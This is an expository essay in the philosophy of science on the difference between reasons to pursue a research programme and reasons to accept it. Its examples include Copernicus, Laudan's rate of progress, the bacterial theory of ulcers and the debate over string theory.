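# Reasons to Pursue a Research Programme and Reasons to Accept It

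## The problem of choosing what to work on

Philosophers of science distinguish between accepting a theory and pursuing it. A researcher who accepts a theory reasons and acts as if it were true, while one who pursues it spends effort developing, applying or testing it, whether or not they believe it. A theory is pursuit-worthy to the degree that it deserves this effort, given the time and resources the work requires and what else the researcher could be doing. The current literature on pursuit-worthiness, which dates from the 1970s, concerns what counts as a good reason for pursuit and how far such reasons can differ from reasons for acceptance.

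The standard example comes from sixteenth-century astronomy. In the received system, which went back to Ptolemy, the planets and the sun circled a stationary earth; Copernicus proposed that the earth moves round the sun. *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement* (Lichtenstein 2021) argues that Copernicus had only one developed system to choose when he began work, and that it is therefore wrong, most clearly in his own case, to see the dispute as a contest over which of two systems described the heavens better. Even by his own standards, nothing then available did better than Ptolemy's system. In the preface to *De Revolutionibus* (1543), he complained that astronomers had achieved accuracy by adding ever more geometrical devices, such as epicycles (circles riding on circles) and equants (off-centre points about which a planet's motion is uniform), so that the system could be simple or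 accurate but not both. This complaint alone gave him no reason to abandon the system. He also needed to make two judgements about the future: that further revision from within would not make the Ptolemaic system both simpler and more accurate, and that a fundamental rearrangement might.

The disagreement was of the same kind after 1543. Many astronomers admired how Copernicus had eliminated the equant, and some, including Tycho Brahe and a group at Wittenberg, used his method in earth-centred models. Astronomers also broadly agreed that a moving earth conflicted with Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall towards the centre of the universe. Some took this as a reason to keep the earth still, while others, including Kepler and Galileo, looked for a different physics. This is better evidence for Lichtenstein's reading than the preface is, because people who agreed about the strengths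 and faults of the theory as it stood chose different work. He concedes that an astronomer's confidence in particular claims, such as that the earth is at the centre, influenced the choice, and denies only that it settled the matter.

On a simple view of scientific rationality, it seems reckless of Copernicus to have left the best-supported theory for one that hardly existed. Laudan and Laudan (1989) state the general difficulty, the problem of innovation, in *Dominance and the disunity of method*. If the standards for accepting a theory are demanding, they ask, "how can it ever be rational for scientists to utilize new theories", when these are likely to be less well tested and less fully worked out than their older rivals? Fischer (2026) quotes this passage in *Scientific Promise* as a challenge to the view of science as a rational enterprise. Theories gain support through scientists' work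 on them, so if scientists work only on theories that already have support, no new theory will gain it.

Fischer distinguishes this problem from the ordinary difficulty of deciding under uncertainty, which investors and poker players also face. A poker player who bets on an uncertain hand can still be playing the odds, whereas a scientist who takes up the newcomer seems to knowingly act against the better reasons. Novelty may be good for a career, so a researcher who rushes into print may be acting sensibly for herself, but the problem is whether she has a reason that serves knowledge.

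### Discovery and justification

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science had little to say about choosing what to work on, in large part because of a distinction that Hans Reichenbach drew in the 1930s. The context of discovery covers how a scientist actually arrives at a theory, including any guesswork, taste and luck, which psychologists and historians can describe. The context of justification covers the argument for the theory, set out in the logical order a philosopher would give it. On this view, anyone judging whether the scientist reasoned well can do so only in the context of justification. Richardson, in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, notes that the idea is older but became canonical through Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938).

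Laudan points out that Reichenbach used the contexts of discovery and justification to distinguish a full historical account of an episode from a reconstruction that keeps only what bears on whether the hypothesis is true. The two contexts are easily mistaken for successive stages, finding a theory and then defending it. The reconstruction leaves out considerations that were rational but had no such bearing, such as those behind a decision to spend ten years on an untested idea. A scientist can make that decision well or badly, so it calls for evaluation as well as description, but a good decision need not make the idea more likely to be true.

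Reichenbach recognised that a theory can deserve attention before anyone has tested it. *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning* (Nyrup 2017) traces how he handled such cases. He held that Einstein's theory of gravitation was a great discovery even before astronomers confirmed it, because the known facts already gave it inductive support. He said that the analogies that led Schrödinger to his version of quantum mechanics could be an excellent guide, but he left them unanalysed as part of discovery. So for Reichenbach, a reason for working on an untested theory had to be either a weak reason for believing it or a piece of psychology. Neither option explains why it was reasonable to work on Copernicus's theory. If reasons for work are only weak reasons for belief, the established theory will usually have more of them, and scientists should work on that instead. If they are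 psychology, nobody can criticise a choice of project. Later philosophers who tried to widen the scheme often kept Reichenbach's assumption. Wesley Salmon, for example, in 1967 treated the plausibility of a hypothesis before testing as its prior probability.

### Kuhn and Lakatos

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* describes this older philosophy as a study of the "finished products" of science. Thomas Kuhn, Imre Lakatos and Larry Laudan were among those who turned to studying how theories change, which made the question of what to work on hard to ignore.

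Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that evidence does not settle the choice between an old paradigm (a field's shared framework of theory, methods and model solutions) and a new one, and that early converts act on faith in what the new one will do. In a 1977 essay he listed five criteria that scientists share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He thought these work as values that people weigh differently, not as rules that dictate an answer. Some of this is baffling as an account of acceptance, since faith in a theory's future is a poor reason to believe it is true. Nyrup, following earlier work by Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer, finds most of it sensible if "theory choice" means choosing what to work on. Kuhn himself described the issue between paradigms as which one should guide research on problems that neither had yet solved.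 But he did not keep choosing what to work on separate from choosing what to accept, and elsewhere in the 1977 essay he discusses theory choice as though it depended on how probable each scientist thinks a theory is. Lichtenstein finds the same ambiguity in "fruitfulness", which can mean that a theory has already disclosed new phenomena or that it promises to.

A field can be strict about which theories it accepts while some of its members work on theories that fall well short of that standard. Kuhn overlooked this when he argued that science needs its members to disagree about the criteria for judging theories. He reasoned that if they all applied the same low standard, the whole field would move from one attractive novelty to the next, and if they all applied the same high standard, nobody would try anything new. He assumed that one standard has to decide both which theories to accept and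 which to work on.

Lakatos came nearer to separating reasons to pursue a programme from reasons to accept it. He judged research programmes instead of single theories. A programme is a series of theories with a hard core of assumptions that its researchers agree not to change, plus a positive heuristic, a set of suggestions about what to change instead when observations do not fit. In Copernican astronomy, one might put the motion of the earth in the hard core and the number and arrangement of epicycles in the part open to revision. A programme is theoretically progressive when its changes lead to predictions that the earlier version did not make, and empirically progressive when some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating when researchers change it only to fit observations already made, and the changes predict nothing new or nothing that observation confirms. Lakatos thought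 an occasional striking prediction could redeem a programme after a long run of failures. He conceded that one would know this only in hindsight, and Paul Feyerabend used the concession against him.

Lakatos still wrote of "accepting" theories, but he put the word in inverted commas, and in a 1968 paper he used subscripts to distinguish three senses of it. As Nyrup shows, two of these senses amount to certifying that a theory deserves serious testing. In those senses, a scientist may accept a theory she knows has made false predictions, or accept two theories that contradict each other. Only the third sense concerns relying on a theory in practice.

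### Laudan's two contexts

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan distinguished the context of acceptance from the context of pursuit. In the context of acceptance, scientists choose among competing theories the one they will treat "as if it were true". In the context of pursuit, they decide what to work on, and they often choose theories "patently less acceptable, less worthy of belief, than their rivals". Laudan applied this distinction to single theories and to research traditions, his near equivalent of Lakatos's programmes. A scientist can alternate between two traditions that contradict each other, which would be incoherent if working in a tradition meant accepting it.

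Laudan (1981), in *The Philosophy of Progress*, also used Copernicus as a test case. He held that it was rational for the early Copernicans to work on heliocentrism but unreasonable for them to accept it. The historian Robert Westman had attributed some of the early support to personal motives, suggesting that Rheticus, Copernicus's pupil, wanted a father figure. Laudan replied that this might well be true but could not make it reasonable to believe an astronomical theory. He granted that in the sixteenth century the Ptolemaic system, and Tycho's compromise with a stationary earth, had the better claim to acceptance, even though heliocentrism later won. Similarly, he thought it was irrational to accept Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1930s, though geologists now accept something rather like it.

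Separating the context of pursuit from the context of acceptance solves the problem of innovation only if the standard for pursuit can favour the less acceptable theory. As Fischer observes, a lower standard is not enough, because the established theory meets it too and the scientist still has no reason to prefer the new one. Laudan proposed the rate of progress, roughly how fast a tradition has lately been solving problems, as a standard that can favour the new theory. Laudan and Laudan later argued that scientists in the same field do not all use the same standards, so some can have good reason to take up a theory that others still reject. That may well explain how a community comes to innovate, but it is less helpful to a single scientist who thinks the old theory is better by her own standards and wants to know whether she may leave it anyway. If Lichtenstein is right, Copernicus was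 in that position.

### What is pursued, when, and by whom

In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer spell out "worth pursuing" as a scheme: it is rational for Y to pursue X if and only if pursuing X serves the set of goals Z. Philosophers have mostly taken X to be a theory or research programme, but it can also be a question, experiment or technology, and the grounds for judging these differ. A new instrument need not explain anything, for example, and is judged by how useful, manageable and dangerous it would be. Fischer thinks the literature has neglected experiments in particular, even though a theory's promise depends on whether anyone can find a way to test it. The judgment also depends on the goals, so someone may consider nuclear physics well worth pursuing for the sake of knowledge and nuclear weapons not worth pursuing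 at all.

Three further distinctions recur throughout the debate.

A project's *ex ante* pursuit-worthiness depends on the information available before the work is done, and its *post hoc* pursuit-worthiness depends on how the work turned out. Copernicus's project was a gamble when he began it, but looking back from 1700 it was a great success. The two are connected, because past results are often the best evidence about whether to continue. But a critic who faults a scientist of the 1530s for missing what only the next century could show is using *post hoc* evidence to judge an *ex ante* choice.

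A project is comparatively pursuit-worthy if it deserves effort more than another project does, and absolutely pursuit-worthy if it is worth the resources it requires. A physicist may rank a new particle collider above every rival proposal and still doubt that it is worth several billion dollars. Šešelja and colleagues show that ranking projects individually can also mislead a funder, because the top project may use up a budget that would have been better spent on two others together.

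Individual pursuit-worthiness depends on a particular researcher's skills, equipment and aims, while communal pursuit-worthiness depends on what would benefit the field. A philosopher can think that climate research deserves a great deal of effort and still be justified in doing none of it. Šešelja and colleagues use this distinction to argue against Kuhn, who thought that researchers in a field must disagree if they are to try different things. Researchers can agree that three theories all deserve work and each choose a different one.

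A neural network is a computer program that passes numbers through many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections using examples. AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems reliably act as their developers or users intend. Both raise the problem of innovation. Researchers worked on neural networks in the 2000s while most of their field preferred other methods, and people who propose alignment agendas ask for money and years of work before they have results that outsiders would accept as success.

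## What it means to accept a theory and what it means to pursue it

Laudan's solution to the problem of innovation depends on acceptance and pursuit being different attitudes with different reasons behind them.

### Acceptance and belief

To accept a theory, in Laudan's sense, is to treat it as if it were true. According to Laurie Anne Whitt's 1990 account, which Fischer quotes, a scientist who accepts a theory believes that it is the best explanation available, and that it is either empirically adequate, meaning that it fits everything observable, or the most effective solver of problems in its field. Scientific realists, who think that science aims to describe the world truly even where nobody can observe it, are also committed to believing that the theory is at least approximately true and that the things it posits exist.

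All of these commitments are beliefs, but only the realist's is a belief that the theory is true. So someone can accept a theory without believing it, as physicists seem to do with the standard model of particle physics. Dawid (2017) points out in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* that the model is highly successful, but physicists know it can only approximate some deeper theory that includes gravity. They still rely on it to predict what a particle collider should show.

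Philosophers do not all use the word "acceptance" in this way. For Bas van Fraassen, accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to tackle new phenomena with its concepts. Lichtenstein objects that this could be a commitment to use the theory as it stands or to develop it further, and that a scientist may well do one without the other. Cabrera, in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, uses "acceptance" for a commitment to pursue a theory without necessarily believing it, which is almost the reverse of what Laudan meant. So two philosophers can seem to disagree about whether physicists should accept string theory when they only mean different things by "accept".

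### What counts as pursuit

Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, start from Peter Achinstein's 1990 account of pursuit. On this account, scientists pursue a hypothesis when they work it out in the ordinary ways: they state it as precisely as possible, relate it to other hypotheses, apply it to new areas, and derive and test its consequences. Pursuing a hypothesis does not include believing that it is true, that it is probable, or even that it is more probable than it seemed before one considered its competitors. Fischer, following Whitt, adds that scientists can also pursue a theory by using it elsewhere, as when chemists used quantum mechanics to help develop theories of their own.

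Pursuing a theory is an action, so some limits on belief do not apply to it. Cabrera gives two examples. A scientist can choose to draft a grant proposal and hire technicians, but she usually cannot choose to find a theory convincing. A belief also needs content definite enough to be true or false, but she can work on an idea that is still vague or metaphorical, hoping to make it definite.

### How acceptance and pursuit come apart

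Ernan McMullin observed in 1976 that we cannot judge how much research is left in a theory from its standing. Some of the best-established theories have very little left to offer, while a theory full of untested suggestions has a doubtful standing because they are untested. Thomas Nickles, whom Fischer follows here, illustrated the point about well-established theories with two achievements that solved long-standing problems.

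One was David Hilbert's work on invariants, algebraic quantities that stay the same under certain changes of variables. On Nickles's account, Hilbert's results marked the end of a research programme. Mathematicians accept them because he proved them, but they left little to do in the programme. The other was James Watson and Francis Crick's discovery of the structure of DNA. The structure suggested how genetic material could copy itself, and a field of research grew from that idea. Knowing only that both results were acceptable would not have been enough to decide which to build a career on.

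### The bacterial theory of ulcers

The usual example of a theory worth pursuing before it was acceptable is the theory that bacteria cause many peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper gut. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to pursue it around 1980, when the consensus was that excess acid caused ulcers, often because of stress. According to Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, the evidence was against the theory. A great deal of research supported the acid theory, and treatments based on it worked reasonably well. A well-known 1954 study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer also suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach.

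In their favour, Marshall and Warren had observed bacteria from stomachs, and Palmer's study was flawed because he had not used the silver stain that reveals such bacteria. Fleisher thinks this made the bacterial theory a live option but fell far short of establishing it. He supposes that a reasonable person would have put its probability at about 0.15. *Quantifying Evidence for Competing Biomedical Hypotheses using Large Language Models* dates Warren and Marshall's case against the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* to 1984, and general acceptance only to a consensus at the US National Institutes of Health in 1994. The two men won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

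In the usual account, Palmer's study also explains why research on bacteria had stopped. Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in the stomach lining, which supposedly ended this research for decades. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, trace this account mainly to Warren and Marshall themselves. They tested it with a digital text analysis of the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's paper, and concluded that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial hypothesis by then.

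They find several other reasons for its decline. Early in the century, two researchers had each blamed a particular bacterium, but others could not reproduce their findings. One of the two, Edward Rosenow, thought that the bacteria responsible lived in and around the mouth, and recommended surgically removing infected tissue, which proved dangerous and impractical. Meanwhile, cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion proved an effective treatment for ulcers. By around 1950, many doctors thought that ulcers had several causes at once, rather than just acid or bacteria. One theory from that year weighed factors such as personality, emotional strain and heredity against the body's resistance, and did not mention bacteria.

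The example still works after this revision, because Marshall and Warren made their choice long after the events in question. If anything, the revision makes the bacterial theory look harder to accept in 1980, since Palmer's work had never been the only evidence against it and a flaw in his method left the other evidence in place. But the early failures involved different bacteria, and in Rosenow's case a different part of the body. The theory Marshall and Warren took up was to that extent new, and the poor record of earlier bacterial theories was weaker evidence against it than the summary "doctors had tried bacteria and given up" would suggest.

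### Flat earths and false models

Some theories that a consensus rejects deserve more of a chance than others. Fleisher counts a theory as a live option if some evidence supports it, or if a researcher has good grounds for discounting the evidence against it. The claim that the earth is flat meets neither condition, though its defenders may believe it does, and it is worth neither accepting nor pursuing. It is also very easy to test, so testability is not enough to make a theory worth pursuing, since people may have run the tests long ago.

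Scientists also work on models that, unlike the bacterial theory, have no chance of being true. In the Ising model of magnetism, a magnet is a grid of tiny arrows that point up or down and influence their neighbours. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, households move when too few of their neighbours resemble them. Duerr and Fischer note that both models deliberately and grossly distort what they represent, but that researchers still widely consider them worth exploring. Laudan said that scientists neither believe such ideal cases nor accept them as true, but that it would be just as wrong to say that scientists reject them.

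### Does the distinction collapse?

A critic can grant all these cases and still argue that pursuit is only a weaker form of acceptance. The critic would say that it is rational to work on a theory only if one has grounds for thinking it promising, and that to think it promising is to believe something about it. Whatever shows that a theory is promising would also show, to some degree, that it is true. Reasons for pursuit would then be reasons for acceptance, only weaker. Cabrera calls this view reductionism. In the most precise version of the view, a theory is worth pursuing only if its probability exceeds some threshold well below one half, perhaps 0.1 or 0.2.

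If "promising" means that work on a theory is likely to increase knowledge, it is hard to deny that rational pursuit requires grounds for thinking the theory promising. But the work may increase knowledge by showing that the theory is false. Cabrera gives the example of a researcher who tests ten rival hypotheses in order to eliminate nine. She has good grounds for testing each one, even though she knows in advance that most will fail.

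Someone who finds a theory promising believes that it is worth working on, which is different from believing that it is true. Fleisher points out that the testability of the bacterial theory was strong evidence that Marshall and Warren ought to work on it, but only weak evidence that bacteria cause ulcers. A person can therefore be confident that a theory is worth working on while doubting that it is true. Achinstein's definition allows for this, because it excludes taking a stand on whether the hypothesis is true but not on whether the work is worth doing.

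So the argument depends on the claim that evidence of promise is evidence of truth. Cabrera offers several counterexamples to the threshold version. General relativity and quantum theory contradict each other in their present forms, so the probability that both are exactly true is zero, yet physicists are plainly reasonable to pursue them. Models such as Ising's also fall below any threshold. And practical matters affect whether a theory is worth pursuing but not whether it is true. For example, nobody should pursue a theory whose equations would take ten million years to write down.

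These examples are not equally good. The practical one shows only that promise is not the sole consideration, which a reductionist can accept. In the case of the two physical theories, a reductionist can reply that physicists do not pursue the conjunction, and that each theory on its own might be reasonably probable. The false models are harder to explain away. A reductionist could require instead that work on the model will probably lead to a better theory that is true. That is sensible, but it abandons the original claim, because the evidence now concerns what the work will produce rather than whether the model is true.

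Cabrera also argues from the mathematics of probability. A theory can never be more probable than the conjunction of its consequences. If a theory T entails C₁ and C₂, then P(T) ≤ P(C₁ and C₂), because the consequences are true whenever T is true and perhaps in other cases as well. Cabrera's example is Newton's theory of gravity, which scientists prefer to the bare conjunction of Galileo's law of falling bodies and Kepler's laws of planetary motion because it covers so much more. (Newton's theory slightly corrects those laws, but the inequality holds for whatever the theory does entail.) By contrast, it is almost certain that opium puts people to sleep because it has some sleep-inducing property, but that hypothesis is not worth a career of research. Scientists therefore cannot be ranking projects above the threshold by probability alone, although this does not refute the threshold itself,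 which only sets a minimum.

The reductionist is still partly right. Early empirical success is some evidence that a theory is true and, as Duerr and Fischer say, can also be a legitimate reason to keep working on it.

### Reasons that serve inquiry without being evidence

Fleisher calls reasons for pursuit "inquisitive reasons". Such a reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action because the action will probably help an inquiry succeed, and in the right way. Testability is his clearest example. Most testable theories are false, so testability hardly raises a theory's probability, but researchers learn something from a test whatever the result. A useful analogy also provides an inquisitive reason. Picturing the atoms of a gas as billiard balls suggests new predictions, and testing them is informative even if they fail.

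Some facts count in favour of pursuing a theory and against believing it. In 1980 almost nobody was working on the bacterial theory of ulcers. This suggested that competent people thought it unlikely, but it also meant that Marshall and Warren could contribute more by working on it than by joining the many researchers studying acid. Such cases are the best reply to the claim that evidence that a theory is promising is also evidence that it is true.

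Solving the problem of innovation requires reasons that serve knowledge, so it matters whether inquisitive reasons are epistemic or merely practical. Fleisher argues that they are epistemic because, like evidence, they apply to people regardless of what those people want. He imagines Archer, an archaeologist who cares about good weather and not at all about the truth. Archer can work on a hypothesis that many others are pursuing and that takes him to a pleasant climate, or on one that few are pursuing and that takes him somewhere bleak. If he chooses the pleasant climate, we can still fault him as an inquirer, even though he gets what he wants.

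Another of Fleisher's invented examples is harder for his view to handle. Sammy is a scientist who is slightly more productive on days when she eats a good sandwich. Laboratory A, where she would work on theory A, is near her favourite sandwich shop, while laboratory B has no such shop nearby. Being near the shop would make her inquiry more successful, but this does not seem to be an epistemic reason to pursue theory A. Fleisher replies that it promotes inquiry in the wrong way. People are bad at weighing very small considerations and can handle only so many at once, so it is better for the standards of inquiry to exclude whole classes of them, such as the quality of the local food.

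This excludes the reason only because it is weak. Fischer infers that if food made a large enough difference to research, it would become an epistemic reason. Yet it would still be odd to say that theory A was more worthy of pursuit because of its canteen. Fischer therefore distinguishes the merits of the theory from those of the setting in which people work on it. That is reasonable, but Fleisher cannot use this distinction to separate epistemic from practical reasons, because he counts a shortage of people working on a theory as an epistemic reason, and that shortage is also a fact about the theory's setting. Nobody in this exchange has convincingly distinguished the two kinds of reason. The reply to reductionism doesn't require that distinction, however, since nobody counts a sandwich shop as evidence for theory A.

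### Working hard on a theory without believing it

A researcher can give a programme the years it needs without believing in it. In earlier work, Fleisher calls the commitment she needs endorsement. Someone who endorses a theory defends it in debate, reasons from it in her research and sticks with it through setbacks. She may do all this while thinking the theory more likely false than true, provided she regards it as a live option. Because endorsement does not require belief, a researcher can decide to commit herself to a theory even though people can seldom believe at will.

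Fleisher also argues that fields benefit from committed advocates, who look for evidence that others would not bother to seek and find answers to objections. In a lone thinker this would be motivated reasoning and a fault, but where colleagues are free to criticise, it helps to divide up the work. He cites psychological studies in which groups whose members disagreed were better at spotting invalid inferences and solving logic puzzles. Those tasks are short, so the studies give little evidence about whether someone can defend a theory for twenty years without coming to believe it. The physicist Carlo Rovelli, in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), thinks that scientists who have devoted their lives to a theory find it hard to give up, and keep relying on weak arguments for it when the results are against them. Endorsement can also mislead outsiders, who may take an advocate's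 defence of a theory as a report of what she believes.

### String theory

Rovelli was writing about string theory, which physicists and philosophers have argued for years about whether to pursue and whether to accept. The theory replaces point-like particles with tiny vibrating strings, and its supporters hope it will unite gravity with the other three fundamental forces. Testing it directly would require energies several orders of magnitude higher than existing accelerators can reach. The theory also has something like 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions, and nobody knows which of them, if any, describes our universe. Some physicists are still highly confident in it. Cabrera mentions that Joseph Polchinski calculated its probability at 98.5 per cent, though perhaps not entirely seriously.

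Dawid holds that physicists can have good grounds for such trust without any experimental test. He uses the definition of confirmation common among philosophers, on which evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if P(H | E) > P(H), that is, if E makes H more probable. Here H is the hypothesis that the theory is viable, meaning that its predictions agree with all the data anyone could collect up to a given energy. The evidence is "non-empirical" in that the theory does not predict it. Dawid cites three kinds: physicists have looked for alternatives to string theory and found none; the theory turns out to explain things that seemed unconnected; and earlier theories of the same kind in particle physics succeeded. According to *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), these work together because each suggests that few theories could fit what physicists already know, and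 the fewer the possible rivals, the more likely it is that the theory they have is right.

Cabrera argues that these are good reasons to work on string theory but poor reasons to believe it. If a theory is the only serious option, it makes sense to continue with it, since further work may solve its problems or point to a replacement. String theory's resemblance to successful theories is an analogy, and scientists often use analogies to decide what to try. Its power to connect separate facts makes it worth developing because explanation is one of the aims of science.

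Dawid had considered and rejected a reading of this kind. He grants that physicists have purely strategic reasons for choosing projects, such as finishing an existing theory before searching for another. But he thinks these reasons matter only when the alternatives are about equally likely to be viable, so a strong commitment to a theory must rest on grounds for trusting it. He adds that fundamental physics seeks knowledge for its own sake, so learning that a theory is probably right is valuable in itself, especially when a conclusive test may be more than a generation away.

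The ulcer case counts against the first of these points, because the bacterial theory was much less likely than its rival and was still worth somebody's time. Dawid's second point is sounder, but it shows only that physicists have reason to want to know how probable string theory is. They could want to know this just as much if the probability were low.

Cabrera claims slightly more than he establishes. He accepts a proof by Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger that a lack of alternatives can raise a theory's probability under certain assumptions. If so, the arguments provide some evidence for string theory and support more than its pursuit. But a rise from 1 to 3 per cent would satisfy Dawid's definition of confirmation and still leave string theory far from acceptable. Dawid wants to make fairly high probabilities plausible, which requires that the search for alternatives failed because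 few exist. If it failed because most of the field was working on string theory, the failure is weak evidence for the theory and also a reason for someone to look for alternatives.

Rovelli denies that the search failed. He works on a rival approach, loop quantum gravity, and *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* quotes his remark that its supporters, given their own assumptions, also call it "the only game in town". Defenders of string theory reply that loop quantum gravity does not try to unify all the forces and so is not a true alternative. For Cabrera's purposes, a rival matters little because physicists can reasonably pursue both. Even the critics Cabrera discusses agree that string theory deserves some work. Rovelli wrote in 2005 that it was worth pursuing, though badly incomplete, and the physicist Lee Smolin's main complaint in 2006 was that it received too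 much of the field's attention.

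## Signs that an unproven theory is promising

Laudan held that it is "always rational to pursue" a research tradition with a higher rate of progress than its rivals. The rate of progress is the number of new problems a tradition solves per unit of time. Fischer compares this rule with Laudan's rule for acceptance, which is to choose the theory that has solved the greatest number of significant problems. The problems can be empirical, such as an observation that needs explaining, or conceptual, such as a clash with another well-founded theory. A young tradition may have solved few problems overall but be solving new ones quickly, so a scientist can have reason to work in it while accepting its rival.

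Laudan's example comes from early nineteenth-century chemistry. The dominant tradition explained reactions by elective affinities, each substance's tendency to combine with some substances rather than others. It had gathered support for a century and accounted for many reactions. John Dalton's theory that each element consists of atoms with a characteristic weight was new and faced serious problems. But it predicted that elements combine in fixed ratios by weight, and in simple multiples of those ratios. Twelve grams of carbon, for instance, combine with sixteen grams of oxygen to make one gas and with thirty-two to make another. Chemists could use such figures to work out relative atomic weights, and an active programme of measurement followed.

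The rule seems somewhat plausible at first. A fast-moving field tends to raise new questions, many of them still easy. If a tradition has solved little for decades, people have probably already answered its easy questions.

### Working out a rate

Suppose an old tradition has solved 200 problems, 5 of them in the last ten years, and a new one has solved 12 in the six years since it began. A scientist deciding which to accept should choose the old tradition because it has solved more problems. A scientist deciding which to work on should choose the new one because it has solved 2 problems a year (12/6), compared with the old tradition's recent rate of 0.5 (5/10).

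Now suppose that 40 people work in the new tradition and 5 in the old. The new tradition solves 2/40 = 0.05 problems a year per worker, and the old one 0.5/5 = 0.1, so the old one now ranks higher. Laudan's rate does not correct for the number of workers. Fischer notes that a line of research may make no progress only because everyone is working on something that looks more fruitful, which is no evidence that it lacks promise. Also, people who join a tradition because its uncorrected rate is high will probably raise that rate further. Dividing by the number of workers removes this effect, but an average over five people does not show how much a sixth would add.

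The result also depends on the period over which the rate is measured, which Laudan does not specify. If the old tradition is a century old, its 200 problems average 2 a year over that century, the same rate as the new one. Fischer finds the same difficulty in particle physics. In 2012 physicists discovered the Higgs boson, the last particle that their standard model predicted, and in more than a decade since then they have found no conclusive sign of any new particle beyond it. The field's rate of progress is poor over that decade, but over the last hundred years the field has been hugely successful.

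A rate from any period also doesn't show what will happen next. Physicists who want a new collider, a machine that smashes particles together at high energy, have to explain the weak recent record. But the record alone is not enough reason to refuse them, because the new machine would reach energies that nobody has explored. Someone deciding on the next ten years of work still needs to find out whether the trend will continue.

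A theory that someone thought of last week has no rate of progress. It can acquire one only if people work on it, and the first of them must have had some other reason to start. Copernicus, for example, could not have appealed to recent successes of heliocentrism. This does not refute Laudan's rule, which states a sufficient condition for rational pursuit and so does not forbid work on a theory without a record. But the rule also gives no reason for such work, and the problem of innovation is most acute at that stage.

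Finally, comparing theories by the problems they solve requires a way to count problems. In a reply to critics, Laudan admitted that he still needed clear criteria for telling problems apart and weighting their importance, but he insisted that their number was finite. On his account, a theory solves a problem if, given the initial conditions, it entails a description of the observed state of affairs, and people have observed only finitely many of these. He thought this gave him an advantage over Lakatos and Karl Popper, who wanted to compare theories by their content, because every theory has infinitely many consequences.

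Even a finite count of solved problems can be ambiguous. If ten of the new tradition's twelve solutions apply the same calculation to ten different compounds, a critic may count them as one. That leaves three solutions in six years, or 0.5 a year, and the new tradition is no longer ahead. Fischer adds that scientists who disagree about which programme to pursue will probably also disagree about which problems matter, so they can't expect a count to settle the argument.

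### Past performance and untested potential

In 1976, McMullin distinguished a theory's proven fertility from its untested fertility. Proven fertility is how well the theory has performed so far, including how it has coped with anomalies, and it bears on whether to accept the theory. Untested fertility is the theory's potential for further research, which depends on how likely it is to yield interesting extensions, solve outstanding problems, unify separate areas or open new ones. Even a new theory can have untested fertility. McMullin did not explain what gives a theory this potential or how anyone could detect it. As Fischer remarks, McMullin also separated past and future performance too sharply, because a good record is often a useful guide to how a theory will perform.

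In 1992 Whitt tried to fill the gap with a list of "indices of theory promise". Two are historical, meaning they concern the theory's record. Conceptual viability is a theory's demonstrated ability to refine its concepts, take in ideas from other fields and account for a variety of independent phenomena. Empirical fertility is its demonstrated ability to solve problems more accurately, solve more of them and extend into new areas without ad hoc hypotheses, which are assumptions added only to rescue the theory. These indices capture more than a rate does, since a theory that has explained three unrelated things may do better on them than one that has explained ten similar things. But they still require a record, someone still has to choose the period, and empirical fertility still involves counting solved problems.

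Whitt's formal indices are features a theory has now, whatever its history. They matter because researchers can use them to work out what to do next. The two she discusses in detail are analogies and experimental strategies.

An analogy in Whitt's sense maps relations from a domain that scientists know (the base) onto the one they are investigating (the target). Ernest Rutherford, for example, compared the atom to the solar system. The sun is much heavier than the planets, and its distance from them is vast compared with their size. The analogy suggested that an atom has a heavy nucleus, with light electrons circling it at distances vast compared with their own size.

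Whitt gives four conditions for a powerful analogy, and Rutherford's analogy between the atom and the solar system met them all. Scientists must understand the domain it draws on well (specificity), and Rutherford knew in detail how planets move. The theory of that domain must be well established (validity), as the theory of gravity was. The mapping must be exact (clarity), as it was between the nucleus and the sun and between the electrons and the planets. Part of the similarity must still be unexplored (open-endedness), and physicists still had to determine many of the quantities in the atomic model. Once they have worked through such questions, the analogy no longer indicates promise, even if it was a good one.

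An analogy can satisfy all four conditions and still mislead. Electrons, unlike planets, are electrically charged, and according to the physics of the time, a circling charge should radiate away its energy and fall into the nucleus. This was a strong reason not to believe Rutherford's model as it stood. It also gave Niels Bohr a problem to work on, and in 1913 he proposed that electrons can occupy only certain orbits. A mismatch between base and target can therefore be productive, but a researcher cannot use Whitt's conditions to predict whether it will be.

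The other formal index is an experimental strategy, a way of connecting a theory to measurements. This often requires an auxiliary hypothesis, an extra assumption that makes the theory testable. Dalton, for example, assumed that compounds are as simple as possible, so he took a particle of water to contain one hydrogen atom and one oxygen atom. By modern measurements, water contains about eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen, so on Dalton's assumption an oxygen atom weighs about eight times as much as a hydrogen atom. Chemists later concluded that water has two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen atom, which makes the ratio about sixteen. Dalton's assumption was false, but nobody could have calculated an atomic weight from the composition of water without some assumption about how many atoms of each element it contains.

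Whitt thought that such a strategy is more promising when the evidence for it is more varied, and that a theory becomes more promising when scientists can apply a powerful new device or procedure to its problems. Dalton's rule lacked varied support, since he had little independent evidence that nature prefers simple compounds. His theory better illustrates how much a workable procedure can achieve even when one of the assumptions behind it is wrong.

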